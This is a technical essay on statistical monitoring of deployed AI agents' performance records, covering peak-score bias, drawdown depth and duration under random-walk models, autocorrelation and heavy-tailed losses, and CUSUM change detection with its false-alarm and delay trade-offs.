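Averaging the scores before taking the peak requires no extra testing. A weekly average of the 50-task scores has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and 100 days contain 14 full weeks. The best week is expected to be about 4.5 points above the true pass rate, compared with 17 for the best single day. However, the operator sees declines later and in less detail. A fall that starts on a Friday barely affects that week's average, and a fault that lowers one day's score by 35 points lowers the weekly average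 by only 5. A rolling seven-day average reacts sooner than separate weekly averages, but it has more chances to reach a high peak by luck.

The operator can also keep a copy of the version that set the peak and retest it on fresh tasks. Replacing the old result with the new one removes the selection bias. Xu and colleagues measured this bias by ranking models on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the leader's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. They also estimated the bias without new tests, by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the recorded results and measuring how much each sample's winner had benefited from luck. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average difference to 0.73 points.

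A fresh test removes the bias but is still noisy. If the operator tests the old and present versions on separate sets of 50 tasks, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 770 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks usually requires fewer. In Wang's example, two models that each pass about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. But a customer who uses a model through a provider's service may be unable to test the old version because the provider has withdrawn it.

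Viakhirev and colleagues found that testing systems on the same tasks can make the best score much less inflated. They tested eight configurations of one small language model on 64 questions from a general-knowledge test. When every configuration answered all 64 questions, the best score overstated the best true performance by 3.1 points. When each answered its own eight questions, the overstatement was 18.9 points. Part of this difference arose because each configuration answered more questions in the shared test, which took eight times as many model runs.

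A high percentile is another substitute for the maximum. The 95th percentile of the example system's daily scores is about 71%, however long the record is. An average day is still 11 points below that, so the operator has to allow for the gap. The percentile also rises slowly after a real improvement, and in a 20-day record it is nearly the same as the maximum.

Comparing with the mean of a reference period removes the lucky peak. With 30 days of 50 tasks each, that mean has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. But the operator has to choose the period before seeing the scores, because picking the best month of a year brings the bias back. The comparison also misses some real losses. If the system improves from 60% to 70% after the reference period and then falls to 62%, it still looks better than the reference.

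### Is the worst single fall worth measuring?

Chekhlov and colleagues object that the maximum drawdown rests on one event, which is a serious problem for a daily pass rate. Suppose the true pass rate drops from 60% to 55% halfway through the 100 days. The averages of the two halves then differ by about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the decline is easy to detect. The expected maximum drawdown rises only from about 34 points to about 37, while chance alone typically moves it by about 4 points from one record to another. The maximum drawdown is close to useless as an estimate of how much the system has deteriorated, because it depends on two of the 100 scores and makes almost no use of the rest.

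Counting large falls uses more of the record than looking only at the largest. *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (2014) does this for accumulated gains, and an operator can do the same for a daily pass rate by counting the days below a fixed level. An unchanged system with a 60% pass rate scores 44% or less on about one day in 62. This frequency doesn't depend on the length of the record, so operators can also use it to compare systems with records of different lengths.

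The maximum drawdown catches small losses that add up, which is one argument for keeping it. Suppose an operator releases ten updates, each of which lowers the pass rate by 1 point, and tests each version on 500 fresh tasks. The difference between two such tests has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so no single update looks harmful, yet the last version is 10 points worse than the original. Comparing the last version with the earlier peak reveals the loss, but so does comparing it with the mean score from a reference period before the updates, which doesn't depend on one lucky high score. Small losses are therefore a good reason to keep an old baseline instead of comparing each version only with the one before it, but the baseline doesn't have to be the maximum.

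The other argument, that a recovery does not undo the harm already done, is right only if the scores come from users' own tasks, because failures on a separate test set affect no users. On a day when the system passes 44% of 50 users' tasks, it fails 28 users instead of the usual 20, whether the cause is deterioration or bad luck. The maximum drawdown is then part of a record of what happened, not an estimate. But it still exaggerates the harm. That day's score is 33 points below a lucky peak of 77%, but only 16 points below the system's usual 60%.

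*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for looking at the worst outcomes. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a good average. But a pass rate counts a formatting mistake and a deleted file as one failure each, so the day it falls furthest below its peak may not be the day of the worst harm. Rabanser and colleagues measure the frequency and severity of violations separately, leave them out of their overall reliability score, and treat any worsening in them as a breach of a hard limit.

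## How deep and how long a decline in accumulated reward is still normal?

Because a cumulative surplus includes all past luck, its declines can last a long time even when nothing is wrong. However, a sound system's surplus grows on average, which limits how deep and how long its declines are likely to be.

The simplest model of the surplus is a random walk, in which the changes from one period to the next are independent and have mean m and standard deviation s. Here m is the expected reward minus the reference value k, and s is the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose an agent attempts one task per episode, passes 60% of them, and has a reference value of 0.55. Then m is 0.05 and s is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49, so m is about a tenth of s. The ratio m/s is the Sharpe ratio used in finance, measured per episode instead of per year.

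### Deriving the normal depth

The present drawdown is the largest amount by which any earlier value exceeds the present one. The derivation starts from the present and undoes the episodes one at a time. This reversed path starts at zero and falls by m per step on average, and its highest point is the drawdown. Because the changes are independent and all have the same distribution, reversing their order does not affect the probabilities. *The Brownian Drawdown Process* (2023) uses the same reversal for a path with no upward trend.

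The problem is now to find the chance Q(d) that a walk with a downward trend ever climbs to a height d. To reach a height of a + b, the walk must first reach a and then climb another b from there. What happens after it reaches a does not depend on how it got there, so

Q(a + b) = Q(a) × Q(b).

A probability that falls with height in this way must be an exponential, Q(d) = exp(−αd), for some rate α.

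To find α, consider a single backward step of size x. Afterwards the walk has d − x left to climb, so Q(d) must equal the average of Q(d − x) over all possible steps. Dividing both sides by exp(−αd) leaves the condition that exp(αx) averages 1. For normally distributed steps with mean −m and standard deviation s, that average is exp(−αm + α²s²/2), which equals 1 when α = 2m/s². In a long record, therefore,

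P(D > d) = exp(−2md/s²).

The average drawdown is s²/2m. A sound system's drawdown exceeds about 1.5 s²/m only 5% of the time. This is the depth d at which 2md/s² equals ln 20, or about 3.

The second step assumed that the walk lands exactly on a, but a real surplus moves in jumps and can overshoot it. For normal steps, the formula therefore slightly overstates the probability, which makes the 5% depth too large by about 0.6 s. The changes also don't have to be normal. *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* covers random walks with general steps, for which α is the positive number that makes exp(−αX) average 1, where X is the change in the surplus. For the agent with a 60% pass rate, α is 0.408, compared with 0.417 from the normal formula, so the normal approximation is close.

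How the evaluator groups the tasks hardly affects the 5% depth, though it greatly affects a daily pass rate. If the agent does 50 tasks a day, its daily total has 50 times the mean gain and 50 times the variance, so s²/m doesn't change and the 5% depth is still about 7 tasks.

The law describes a long record, but Bermin and Holm (2025) prove in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift* that a shorter record always has a smaller chance of exceeding a given depth. By their exact formula, an agent with m = 0.1 s has a 5% depth of about 8 s after 25 episodes and 12 s after 100, compared with 15 s in the long run. An evaluator who uses the long-run figure from the first day will therefore raise too few alarms early on.

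### The time since the last peak

Over t periods the surplus gains mt on average, while the noise in the total is about s√t. The two are equal when t = s²/m², which is 100 episodes for an agent with m = 0.1 s. Over much shorter stretches, luck can easily hide the gain. Bermin and Holm give the long-run distribution of the time L since the last peak, which depends on the single quantity u = m√t/s:

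P(L > t) = 2(1 + u²) Φ(−u) − 2u φ(u),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. The average time since the peak is s²/2m².

| Chance that a sound system exceeds the value | Depth | Depth if m = 0.1 s | Time since peak | Time since peak if m = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 s²/m | 3.5 s | 0.16 s²/m² | 16 episodes |
| 5% | 1.5 s²/m | 15 s | 2.14 s²/m² | 214 episodes |
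| 1% | 2.3 s²/m | 23 s | 4.2 s²/m² | 420 episodes |

The 5% row matches what Rej and colleagues found for trading strategies. Using the exact probabilities for a ten-year record, they fitted simple curves of 1.50 divided by the Sharpe ratio for depth and 2.14 divided by its square for length. Landolfi recalculated both from the exact probabilities and got 1.498 and 2.144 at a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Halving the mean gain doubles the normal depth but quadruples the normal length, so slow-growing surpluses can have very long declines. Rej and colleagues calculate that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of ending a ten-year record in a decline that has already lasted seven years or more. (The long-run formula gives 8.6 years, but a ten-year record leaves little room for declines that long.) They believe that managers and investors tend to underestimate how deep and long a normal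 decline can be.

### What an extreme decline can mean

Rej and colleagues turn these figures into a test. The manager assumes a Sharpe ratio, works out the 5% depth and the 5% length, and compares them with the current decline. The researchers give three possible explanations for a decline that exceeds either limit. The strategy may be as good as the manager assumed, and the decline may be bad luck. The random walk may be a good model, but with a smaller gain than the manager assumed. Or the model may be wrong, for instance because extreme losses are more common than the normal curve allows, the noise changes over time, or one period's result affects the next.

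The test cannot separate bad luck from an overestimated gain, and the shape of the decline helps little. In the random-walk model, if a sound system gains m per episode on average and its surplus is now d below its peak, the average time since the peak is d/m episodes. An agent with m = 0.1 s that is 15 s below its peak has therefore been falling for about 150 episodes, at an average of 0.1 s per episode. An agent that had really deteriorated, from gaining 0.1 s per episode to losing 0.1 s, would produce the same kind of record. The evaluator needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as a fresh test or a known change to the system.

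A very fast fall is more informative. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, the 5% depth is about 0.95 yearly standard deviations. Rej and colleagues calculate that a decline of that depth has only a 5% chance of being less than about two months old. For the agent with m = 0.1 s, this corresponds to a fall of 15 s in fewer than about 40 episodes. Ordinary bad luck would rarely cause such a fall, so an evaluator who sees one has reason to suspect a sudden fault or rewards that don't fit the model.

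Rej and colleagues also suggest using an extreme decline to revise the assumed gain, by lowering it until the observed depth is exactly the 5% depth. For an agent 20 s below its peak, this lowers m from 0.1 s to 0.075 s. The result is the largest gain that the test would not reject, so it is closer to a ceiling than to an updated estimate, as they describe it. The true gain could be much smaller or even negative.

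They accept that the test will sometimes cast doubt on a strategy that is fine, and prefer to err on the side of caution. The false alarm rate is somewhat higher than 5% if either limit can trigger the alarm, and much higher if the evaluator repeats the test after every episode.

### When good and bad episodes come in runs

Many systems do not produce independent rewards. A customer may submit a batch of similar tasks, or a server may be overloaded for an hour and lower the reward of every episode during that time. Statisticians measure this dependence with autocorrelation, the correlation between a reward and the reward a fixed number of episodes earlier.

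If ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring episodes, ρ₂ the correlation between episodes two apart, and so on, the variance of a long total is the number of episodes times

s² × (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

This long-run variance should replace s² in the formulas for depth and length. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring episodes and halves with each further episode between them. The correlations then add up to 1, and the long-run variance is three times s². For the agent with m = 0.1 s, the 5% depth rises from 15 s to 45 s and the 5% length from 214 episodes to about 640. These limits also depend on the correlations between episodes further apart. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours but zero beyond that, the variance only doubles, and the limits are 30 s and about 430 episodes.

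*It's the autocorrelation, stupid* (2012), by the brokerage firm Newedge, shows how large the effect can be in practice. The firm had a model that predicted a fund's maximum drawdown from its average return, its volatility and the length of its record, and tested it on 67 managed-futures funds. Of the 25 that followed market trends, 23 had smaller maximum drawdowns than the model predicted. Four of the other 42 had drawdowns so deep that they were almost impossible under the model. The autocorrelations added up to −0.42 in one of the trend followers and +0.42 in one of those four, so the long-run variance was 0.16 times what it would be with uncorrelated returns in the first fund and 1.84 times in the second. By the exponential law, if two funds had these autocorrelations but the same average gain and monthly variance, the normal depth of decline would be more than eleven times as large in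 the second as in the first.

Negative autocorrelation can also occur in AI testing. If an evaluator cycles through a fixed set of tasks, a run of easy tasks leaves harder ones for later, so the totals vary less than they would if the results were independent.

The sum of the autocorrelations is hard to estimate from a short reference period. With 400 independent episodes, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. The formula doubles the sum of these correlations, so using five of them gives the multiplier a standard error of about 0.22. Alternatively, one can split the reference period into blocks much longer than a typical run of good or bad results, then divide the variance of the block totals by the number of episodes per block.

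### How the worst decline grows with the record

The maximum drawdown grows with the length of the record, at a rate that depends on whether the surplus is rising. Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004), in *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion*, worked out the expected maximum drawdown for a random path over a time T. In the long run, this expected drawdown grows like the logarithm of T if the path trends upward, like the square root of T if it has no trend, and in proportion to T if it trends downward.

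Bermin and Holm offer a simple way to understand the logarithm. They treat the record as a series of separate drawdowns, each lasting s²/2m², the average time since the last peak. A record of length T then contains n = T ÷ (s²/2m²) of them. Each follows the exponential law with mean s²/2m, and the expected largest of n such values is

(s²/2m) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ (s²/2m) × (ln n + 0.577).

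An agent with m = 0.1 s has an average drawdown of 5 s and an average time since the peak of 50 episodes. The calculation treats a record of 10,000 episodes as 10,000 / 50 = 200 separate drawdowns, the largest of which is expected to be 29 s. Treating the drawdowns as separate is a simplification, but Bermin and Holm prove that it gives the right answer for long records.

If the surplus has no trend, the expected maximum drawdown is 1.2533 s√T, a formula that Malekpour and Barmish (2013), in *A Drawdown Formula for Stock Trading Via Linear Feedback*, take from the earlier work. If the surplus loses an average of c per period, the figure is close to cT + s²/c for large T. (For a rising total, Malekpour and Barmish's long-run approximation is twice what it should be by their own exact formula, so Bermin and Holm's version is safer.)

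| Episodes | Gaining 0.1 s per episode | No gain or loss | Losing 0.1 s per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 s | 40 s | 110 s |
| 10,000 | 29 s | 125 s | 1,010 s |
| 100,000 | 41 s | 396 s | 10,010 s |

When the record becomes ten times as long, the expected worst fall grows by about 12 s for the sound agent. It roughly triples for an agent whose expected reward has dropped to the reference value, and grows about tenfold for one whose expected reward has dropped below it. An evaluator can therefore learn from how the worst fall grows, even without a reliable estimate of m. Plotted against the logarithm of time, a sound agent's worst fall should climb in a roughly straight line, while a failing agent's curves upwards.

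This comparison needs a long record because noise dominates all three agents in the first few dozen episodes, which makes their maximum drawdowns hard to tell apart. The maximum drawdown of a single record also rises in jumps instead of following the average, and for the sound agent its standard deviation in a long record is about 6 s. It reacts slowly to a deterioration that begins late. If the agent's maximum drawdown is 29 s and the agent then starts to lose 0.1 s per episode from a new peak, the maximum will not change for about 290 episodes, although the current drawdown starts to grow at once.

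The logarithm also means that a slightly deeper drawdown takes far longer to appear. *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* describes the typical time to reach a drawdown as growing exponentially with its size. For the sound agent, an extra 5 s of depth nearly triples the waiting time.

The worst fall needs a higher limit than the drawdown at a given moment. Bermin and Holm show that the worst fall in a long record follows a Gumbel distribution, the standard curve for the largest of many values drawn from a distribution with an exponential tail. By this curve, the sound agent has a 5% chance of a fall of more than about 41 s at some point in 10,000 episodes, whereas the 5% limit for the drawdown at a given moment is 15 s. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004), in *Maximum Drawdown*, proposed scaling laws that adjust for the length of the record, so that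 investors could compare funds with track records of different lengths.

### Rare large losses, bursts and long memory

The normal formula can underestimate the depth of a decline when losses are rare but large. Suppose an agent earns 1 point in 99% of episodes and loses 50 points in the other 1%, perhaps because it occasionally deletes a customer's file. With a reference value of zero, its mean gain is 0.49 points and its standard deviation is 5.07. The normal formula gives a 5% depth of 79 points, but the exact figure is 106, about a third deeper. Two failures close together cause a drawdown almost that large.

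Landolfi, a trading practitioner, measures such effects by simulation in a July 2026 preprint. His basic lookup table is based on independent, normally distributed profits and gives the median maximum drawdown and the value that one record in ten exceeds. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2, these are 0.75 and 1.15 yearly standard deviations after two years. (A worked example in the preprint gives 1.05 instead of 1.15.) He then changes the pattern of daily profits while keeping their average and standard deviation the same. The next table shows his results for a Sharpe ratio of 1 over three years. Depths are in yearly standard deviations, and the recovery time is the longest gap between record highs.

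| Pattern of profits | Maximum drawdown: median | Maximum drawdown: one in ten exceeds | Longest recovery: one in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.82 years |
| Many small gains, rare large losses | 1.05 | 2.48 | 1.56 years |
| Many small losses, rare large gains | 1.24 | 1.97 | 1.96 years |
| Symmetrical, with somewhat more extreme days | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.85 years |
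| Normal, but with an uncertain true gain | 1.18 | 2.32 | 2.36 years |

For the agent with m = 0.1 s, one of these years corresponds to 100 episodes, and the yearly standard deviation is 10 s. Such an agent's worst fall in its first 300 episodes would typically be about 12 s, and one agent in ten would have a fall of more than 19 s.

The strategy with rare large losses most resembles an agent that nearly always succeeds but occasionally makes a serious mistake. Its typical worst fall is a little smaller than in the normal case, so most records look reassuring, but the fall that one record in ten exceeds is 32% larger. Part of the increase comes from *volatility clustering*, the tendency of large changes to arrive in bursts. Landolfi varied skewness, extreme values and clustering together because he thinks they occur together in real strategies, so his results do not show how much each contributes.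 He also chose the settings to represent typical styles instead of fitting them to actual funds.

Uncertainty about the gain matters about as much as the shape of the noise. Landolfi calculates a standard error of 0.71 for a Sharpe ratio of 1 estimated from three years of data. When he drew the true ratio at random with that spread, the one-in-ten maximum drawdown rose by 23% and the one-in-ten recovery time by 30%. His conclusion that uncertainty has a larger effect than any trading style holds for the recovery time, but rare large losses had a larger effect on the maximum drawdown. An evaluator has the same problem when estimating m. With a reference period of 400 episodes, the standard error of the estimated gain is 0.05 s. If the estimate is 0.1 s, the true gain could easily be 0.05 s or 0.15 s, and the 5% depth could be anywhere from 10 s to 30 s.

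Landolfi's largest figures are for *long memory*, in which correlations fade so slowly that their sum has no finite limit. The formula for the long-run variance then doesn't apply. The standard deviation of a total over T days grows as T^H instead of √T, where H, the Hurst exponent, is above one half. If the daily variation stays the same, the maximum drawdown that only one three-year record in ten exceeds is twice the normal figure at H = 0.6, four times at 0.7 and eight times at 0.8.

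Almost all of this increase comes from the faster growth of the total's standard deviation, which alone would multiply the drawdown by 1.9, 3.8 and 7.3. When Landolfi instead fixed the spread of the three-year totals, long memory made the drawdowns shallower than normal, because paths with the same final spread moved more smoothly. The danger therefore lies in estimating daily noise and scaling it up to several years. H is hard to estimate from 750 days of data, so he recommends calculating the limits for several plausible values, such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

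For most purposes, Landolfi suggests a *block bootstrap*. The evaluator picks blocks of consecutive results at random from the reference period, joins them into many artificial records, and measures the drawdowns in each. The blocks must be long enough to preserve runs of good and bad results. This method requires few assumptions, but it cannot produce a kind of failure that never occurred in the reference period. A fitted model can produce failures beyond those observed, but it may be the wrong model, so he advises reporting both results and the gap between them.

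His first version contained an error that an evaluator could easily repeat. It adjusted every simulated path to have the same average, so all the paths ended at the same level. This removed the paths that end low, where the deepest and longest declines tend to occur. Shuffling the results of a reference period has the same fault, because every shuffled record has the same total. Drawing blocks of results with replacement avoids it, because a block can appear twice or not at all, so the totals can vary.

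### How far a fixed policy can stray from its average

The random walk models only the surplus and leaves out the system that produces it. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model the system as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the policy chooses an action, and the system receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and the action. Because each state depends on the previous one, the rewards are generally not independent.

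Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a limit on how far the total reward R of a fixed policy is likely to be from its expected long-run value. If J is the average reward per step in the long run, then after T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − TJ| ≤ K√(2T ln(2/δ)) + H.

K and H come from the relative value V of each state, which is the extra total reward, compared with the average, that the policy is expected to earn by starting there. H, which is unrelated to the Hurst exponent, is the difference in V between the best and worst states. K is the largest possible gap, in one step, between the value of the next state and its expected value.

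The proof splits the deviation into two parts. One is the difference in value between the first and last states, which is at most H. The other is the sum of the surprises, each of which averages zero and is at most K in size. Surprises in opposite directions tend to cancel, so their sum grows only like √T.

For example, an agent might earn 1 point per step while its session works and nothing while the session is stuck. A working session has a 5% chance of getting stuck at each step, and a stuck one has a 20% chance of recovering. In the long run the agent earns 0.8 points per step. Starting with a working session is worth 4 points more than starting with a stuck one, so H is 4. The largest surprise occurs when a working session gets stuck, which makes K 3.8. After 10,000 steps, the total reward should be within 1,036 points of 8,000 with probability at least 95%.

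The theorem's limit is reliable but wide. In this example, neighbouring rewards have a correlation of 0.75, which makes the long-run variance seven times the ordinary variance, and the normal approximation gives a 95% range of only about 207 points on either side. The theorem's range is five times as wide because it allows for the largest surprise at every step, whereas sessions get stuck only occasionally. The limit also applies to the total after a fixed number of steps, not to the worst decline along the way.

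To use the bound, an evaluator must know the long-run average J and calculate K and H, which requires knowing the possible states, the probability of each transition under the policy, and the reward in each state. If every state can be reached from every other under some policy, Sayedana and colleagues allow a cruder version that replaces both K and H with the largest possible reward times the diameter of the process. The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. In the example, if the agent has no choice of actions, the diameter is 20 steps, the average time before a working session gets stuck. The range then becomes 5,452 points on either side of 8,000, which hardly restricts a total that must lie between 0 and 10,000.

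Nobody can write down such a list for a language-model agent, whose state includes its whole conversation, its files and any stored memory. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and a policy with a single long-run average. An agent that can end up permanently in either a high-reward or a low-reward condition has no such average. For most deployed agents, the useful part of the work is therefore its general result that, even when rewards depend on one another, the accumulated reward of a fixed policy under fixed conditions normally deviates from T times its average by an amount that grows like √T, as a random walk does.

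This also affects comparisons between two versions of a system. Sayedana and colleagues show that the totals of two equally good policies can differ by an amount of order √T after T steps. For two separately run copies of the example agent, the standard deviation of the difference between their totals is about 150 points after 10,000 steps and 1,500 after a million. One copy can therefore fall further and further behind in total reward even though the two are identical. Over the same period, the typical difference per step shrinks from 0.015 points to 0.0015.

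## How can a decline be tested while the system keeps running?

When an operator tests a system every day, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. Suppose each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent. The chance that a system that has not declined goes 100 days without an alarm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. On average, the first false alarm comes on day 20.

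The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 daily tests at 5%, each test may have a false-alarm chance of only 0.05%. For a system that passes 60% of 50 fresh tasks a day, this lowers the alarm line from a daily score of about 49% to about 37%. If the true pass rate then falls to 50%, the daily score falls below the line only about one day in 31, so the operator waits a month on average for an alarm.

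The wait is long because the correction still treats each day separately. Two weeks of scores around 50% are strong evidence that a system that used to score 60% has got worse, but no single day's score would raise an alarm. The operator also has to know the number of tests in advance, but a deployed system may run indefinitely. If the operator repeats a test with a fixed error rate forever, it will eventually raise a false alarm. For open-ended monitoring, statisticians therefore usually specify the average time until a false alarm, which they call the average run length.

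### CUSUM and the drawdown are the same thing

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for industrial inspection that carries evidence over from one period to the next. His cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls of the reward r(t) below a reference value k and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + k − r(t)), starting from C(0) = 0.

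The test raises an alarm when C(t), the drawdown of the cumulative surplus S(t), reaches a threshold h. S(t) is the running total of r − k.

1. The running peak is either the old peak or the new value, so M(t) = max(M(t−1), S(t)).
2. Subtracting S(t) gives the drawdown, D(t) = max(M(t−1) − S(t), 0).
3. The surplus has just changed by r(t) − k, so M(t−1) − S(t) = D(t−1) + k − r(t).
4. Therefore D(t) = max(0, D(t−1) + k − r(t)).

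D and C both start at zero and follow the same rule, so they are always equal. With k = 72, the ten daily scores from the first example give a CUSUM of 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0 and 0. The largest value is 4, on day 7, which is the maximum drawdown found earlier. (The starting value of zero counts as a peak, which is why the first day already shows a drawdown of 2.)

A CUSUM alarm has therefore occurred by a given date if and only if the maximum drawdown of the surplus has reached h by then. For example, an agent that gains a tenth of a standard deviation per episode has a 5% chance of a fall of more than about 41 standard deviations within 10,000 episodes, so a CUSUM with that threshold would have a 5% chance of a false alarm over the same period. *Formulas for the Laplace Transform of Stopping Times* (2009) cites work on both CUSUM in quality control and drawdown in finance.

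*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives another way to write CUSUM, as a maximum over all starting dates. In terms of rewards, C(t) is the largest total shortfall over any stretch that ends today, or zero if every such stretch has a net gain. The operator doesn't have to guess when the deterioration began, because the maximum covers every starting date.

After an alarm, the operator can reset the sum to zero or let it run. A drawdown is not reset, so a long deterioration can make it so large that it stays above the threshold long after a repair. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) studies charts that keep running after an alarm but have an upper boundary. A second chart that swaps the roles of the healthy and faulty states signals when the process is healthy again.

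### In what sense is CUSUM optimal?

The general form of CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios. Let p₀(r) be the probability (or probability density) of a reward r when the system is healthy, and p₁(r) the same after deterioration. Each period contributes log(p₁(r)/p₀(r)), which is positive when the reward is more typical of the deteriorated system. For normal rewards with standard deviation s and means μ₀ and μ₁, the contribution is

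((μ₀ − μ₁)/s²) × ((μ₀ + μ₁)/2 − r).

The first factor only changes the units, and the second is k − r, with k halfway between the two means. A CUSUM of shortfalls is therefore the likelihood-ratio test if rewards are normal and k is at the midpoint. For pass-or-fail tasks, the best k is slightly off the midpoint. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it is 0.5503 instead of 0.55.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden asked which alarm rule has the shortest average detection delay among rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least a chosen γ. He judged each rule by its worst case, meaning the least favourable starting date for the change and the least favourable rewards before it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for this problem. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024), this holds when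 the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm exactly γ. When γ is large, the delay is approximately ln γ divided by the average log-likelihood ratio per period after the change. For normal rewards that average is (μ₀ − μ₁)²/2s², so a fall half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent, that the operator knows both distributions, and that the system switches from one to the other at a single moment. Another rule can do better if the deterioration starts at a time that favours that rule, or if it is larger or smaller than the one the operator chose k for. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) proves versions of the optimality result for continuous paths instead of separate periods, and *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) proves one for a continuously monitored process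 when changes and alarms can occur only at set times.

### How much delay does a lower false alarm rate cost?

For Brownian motion, both average times have exact formulas. Measure rewards in units of their standard deviation, so that s = 1, and suppose the mean is m above k when the system is healthy and m below k after deterioration. Let T(d) be the average time until an alarm if the drawdown is now d. While the system is healthy, the drawdown shrinks by m per period on average, with a variance of 1, so T satisfies

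½T″(d) − mT′(d) = −1.

At the threshold the alarm is immediate, so T(h) = 0. At zero the drawdown can't shrink any further, which gives T′(0) = 0. Solving for the slope gives T′(d) = −(exp(2md) − 1)/m, and integrating it from 0 to h gives

mean time between false alarms = (exp(2mh) − 2mh − 1)/(2m²).

After deterioration the drawdown grows by m per period instead. Reversing the sign of m gives

mean delay = (exp(−2mh) + 2mh − 1)/(2m²).

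The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows almost in proportion to it. Suppose the healthy and deteriorated means are 0.5 apart and k is halfway between them, so m = 0.25. The table also gives corrected figures for a system that the operator tests once per period instead of continuously.

| Threshold h | Periods between false alarms | Mean delay | Between false alarms, corrected | Delay, corrected |
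|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 397 | 24 | 738 | 29 |
| 10 | 1,139 | 32 | 2,074 | 37 |
| 12 | 3,171 | 40 | 5,721 | 45 |

The correction is needed because real scores move in jumps, so they overshoot the threshold instead of just touching it. They also overshoot zero, where CUSUM discards the excess. For normal rewards, each overshoot averages about 0.58 standard deviations, so the correction adds 1.17 to h in both formulas. An operator who wants the uncorrected 397 periods between false alarms would set h at about 6.8 instead of 8.

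Raising h from 8 to 12 makes false alarms one-eighth as frequent but delays detection by another 16 periods. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with late detection. The delays are calculated for the worst case, in which deterioration begins when the surplus is at its peak. A sound system is usually somewhat below its peak, which shortens the delay by about four periods on average in the example.

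CUSUM detects a decline much sooner than the corrected daily test at the same false alarm rate. For the system with 50 fresh tasks a day, setting k = 55% and a threshold of about 29 points gives a false alarm about once in 2,000 days, the same as with the Bonferroni line, but detects a fall from 60% to 50% after about 6 days on average instead of 31.

The delay changes a lot if the fall is not the size the operator expected. With h = 8 and k set for a fall of 0.5, the uncorrected delay is 24 periods for a fall of that size and would be about 10 for a fall of 1.0. For a fall of 0.25, the new mean would be exactly k, and the average delay would be h², or 64 periods. A still smaller fall would leave the surplus rising, so CUSUM would detect it only by chance.

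The false alarm rate depends just as heavily on the reference period. An estimate of the healthy mean from 400 independent periods has a standard error of 0.05. At h = 8, the time between false alarms is 397 periods if the estimate is exact, 254 if the true mean is 0.05 below it, and 643 if the true mean is 0.05 above it. Correlation between rewards has a larger effect. If it triples the long-run variance, as in the earlier example, the continuous formula gives a false alarm about every 35 periods.

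### Rewards that depend on one another within an episode

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for such correlated rewards. It considers a trained agent whose policy stays fixed while its environment may change. The agent works in episodes of T steps and receives a reward at each step. Within an episode, the rewards may depend on one another, and their mean and variance may differ from step to step. The episodes are independent of one another, and their rewards follow the same distribution.

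In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which an agent tries to make a two-dimensional cheetah run as fast as possible, correlations lasted for hundreds of steps. They depended on the steps' position in the episode as well as the distance between them, so a single list of autocorrelations could not describe them. Greenberg and Mannor instead treated each episode as one observation with T parts. They used episodes from the reference period to estimate the mean and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of every step and the covariance of every pair of steps.

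Their basic test assumes that deterioration lowers the mean reward by the same amount at every step. It computes a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights

W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹,

where 1 is a column of ones. In words, the weight of each step is the sum of the corresponding column of the inverse covariance matrix. If the steps are independent, each weight is one divided by the variance of that step, so noisy steps count for little. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no other test with the same false alarm rate detects a uniform fall more often, provided that the rewards are normal. Without normality, their test is still at least as powerful as a test on the plain average when it looks back over many episodes.

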